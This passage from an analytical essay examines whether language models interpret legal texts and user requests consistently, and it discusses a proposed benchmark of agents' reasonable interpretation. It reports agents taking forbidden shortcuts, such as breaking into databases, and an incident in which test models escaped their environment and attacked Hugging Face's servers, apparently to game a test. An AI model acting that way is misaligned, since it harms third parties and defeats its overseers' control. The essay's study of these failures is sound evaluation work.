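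The model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a claim and a model. Asking Llama 70B whether it agreed that the person was "not covered", instead of "covered", changed the proportion of verdicts in the policyholder's favour by 44 percentage points.

The headline figure understates how consistent the better models were. GPT-4 reached the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 claims. Some of the wordings, such as "do you disagree that John is not covered?", are also hard for people. The human participants saw only one form of the question, so the study can't show how often rewording would have changed their answers.

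Consistency wouldn't be enough to make a reading correct anyway. Under the plainest wording, three models each gave a single verdict for all 138 claims. For two of them, the verdict was that the person was covered. A majority of people gave that verdict for 84 of the claims, so both models matched the majority 61 per cent of the time without distinguishing between claims.

GPT-4 did better when Purushothama and colleagues compared its probabilities with the answers of more than 1,300 people. Under the plainest wording, the probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the share of people who thought a claim was covered. With a cut-off chosen using the human answers, they predicted the majority's verdict 83 per cent of the time. In one failure, an artist's bathtub cracked while full of paint, and her policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". Only 17 per cent of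 people thought the damage was covered, but GPT-4's probabilities strongly favoured coverage.

Nearly all the models in these two studies are several generations old, and newer ones may vary less with the wording, but they can still respond to other influences. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave frontier models hard legal questions from real cases and found that advocates' arguments could change their answers. The larger models that changed their answers less seemed to have formed their own views. Openness to argument is a virtue in a judge, but a model used as a measuring instrument shouldn't give a different reading because one side argued more skilfully. The experiments couldn't separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of legal content.

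Even a perfectly stable model would not close the second gap. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a term assumes there is one correct answer. It adds that most critics have questioned only whether the model can find that answer. If speakers disagree about whether a trampoline is landscaping, a model that simply answers "yes" hides the disagreement.

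To check a model, researchers also need a benchmark they trust more than the model. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the papers from 37 Supreme Court cases, and it reached the Court's result in 27. He then said he had often found Claude more persuasive than the Court. As Grimmelmann and colleagues note, the Court's decisions then no longer serve as the right answers, so the 27 matches can't show how accurate Claude is.

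Surveys are a better benchmark for public meaning. Grimmelmann and colleagues describe a study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams that compared GPT-3.5's answers about statutory terms with those of 2,800 English speakers in a survey. Three of the four ways of questioning the model gave results that differed significantly from the survey. The fourth might be a useful shortcut if it also predicted new surveys, but its authority would come from the people surveyed.

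Model probabilities, like description lengths, therefore depend on people's choices, including the model, the wording and the way of turning output into a number, so they are not a neutral measure. The parties to a contract could fix those choices in advance, as Arbel and Hoffman suggest. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that when every detail can change the outcome, the parties might as well negotiate the likely disputes directly. This is a good reply for disputes they can foresee, but a fixed method could still save them money on the rest. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues take a middle position in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*; they warn against relying on chatbots for answers but give guidance on using them alongside other tools.

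### The Genie coefficient

In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan proposed the *Genie coefficient*, which measures AI agents by the standard of the reasonable hearer. Human judges decide whether an agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

The measure covers cases in which the user and the agent are both trying to cooperate, and the agent satisfies the request in a way that a reasonable person would reject. It excludes ordinary errors, such as returning the second quarter's figures when asked for the third's, and cases in which an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions.

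Schneier and Raghavan would look for such cases by building tasks around a tempting shortcut, such as forcing a reservation through an airline's database when a flight has sold out. Some tasks would have no honest solution. Others would repeat a request in several contexts, each with a different reasonable response. The tests would run in a sealed copy of a real system and would put the same model in several harnesses to show which limits on its freedom work. Stalling, refusing and asking too many questions would also count against the agent, because otherwise one that did nothing would get a perfect score.

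One proposal is to weight each failure by the harm it would cause, but it doesn't include a formula. Suppose that, over 1,000 tasks, one agent makes 50 small misjudgements with a harm of 1 each, for a total of 50, and another breaks into two databases. If each break-in has a harm of 100, the second agent's total is 200, four times worse. If each has a harm of 20, its total is 40, slightly better. The ranking therefore depends on whether the person choosing the weight for a break-in sets it above or below 25.

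The proposal also needs a single definition of the gap it measures. In a companion essay, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan describe it as the gap between the words we use and what we mean by them. This definition relies on the speaker's intention, which can differ from a reasonable person's reading. An assistant that cancels Maya's two staff meetings on Thursday has done nothing unreasonable, but it hasn't done what she meant.

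The reasonable-person standard is better than private intention for assigning blame. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that users should be accountable for the plain intent of what they asked, and that the system is at fault if it departs from the reasonable meaning. If blame depended on private intention, a user could escape it by claiming afterwards to have meant something else.

The standard works best in extreme cases. The companion essay's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers. Schneier and Raghavan think the aim was to steal the answers to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. No reasonable person would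 have read the task as permitting an attack for either purpose.

Human judges will agree less about whether an agent should spend ten dollars on delivery, and the measures of shared common sense suggest that agreement varies widely by subject. A benchmark could report the proportion of judges who reject an action, rather than a single verdict. Its designers would still have to decide whom to recruit as judges and how much of the user's situation to show them.

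### Rules that developers write

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, told them to look beyond a request's literal wording to the intent and context behind it, and to consider the likely unstated goals of everyone with a stake, including third parties. If the intent remains unclear, the model should usually make a safe guess, state its assumptions or ask. An agent should be more cautious and try to avoid irreversible mistakes.

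In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should pay attention to the person's underlying goals and unstated standards, respect their right to make their own decisions, and care about their long-term well-being. Anthropic explains its reasons at length and generally prefers good judgment to strict rules.

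Under both documents, the model should try to follow the speaker's intention, but it can infer that intention only from evidence that a reasonable hearer would also have. In Maya's case, the assistant would probably keep the parents' meeting under either document, and it would have a reason to check the day if Tuesday was crowded and Thursday nearly empty. OpenAI's wording is more explicit about what to do when doubt remains. Anthropic's reference to long-term well-being goes beyond interpretation, because what is good for Maya may differ from anything she meant.

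Neither document contains a prior or puts a number on "too literally", so a model that took every request at face value could describe its choices as the right balance. The wording has an effect only through training and through the people or models that judge whether a response complies.

There is some evidence that language models don't apply specifications uniformly. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve models requests that forced them to choose between two legitimate values. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Three models that judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec agreed with one another only moderately. The scenarios were designed to be difficult conflicts between principles, so they don't show how often models would disagree about a simple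 request, such as one for coffee.

The insurance experiments are closer to everyday interpretation, since they also involved applying a short written text to particular cases. A similar test for requests would give people and models the same guidance and set of actions, reword the question several times, and record how often each judge changed its verdict. Simple agreement between judges would be misleading here, because two judges who each call 90 per cent of actions reasonable will agree 82 per cent of the time even if their verdicts are unrelated.
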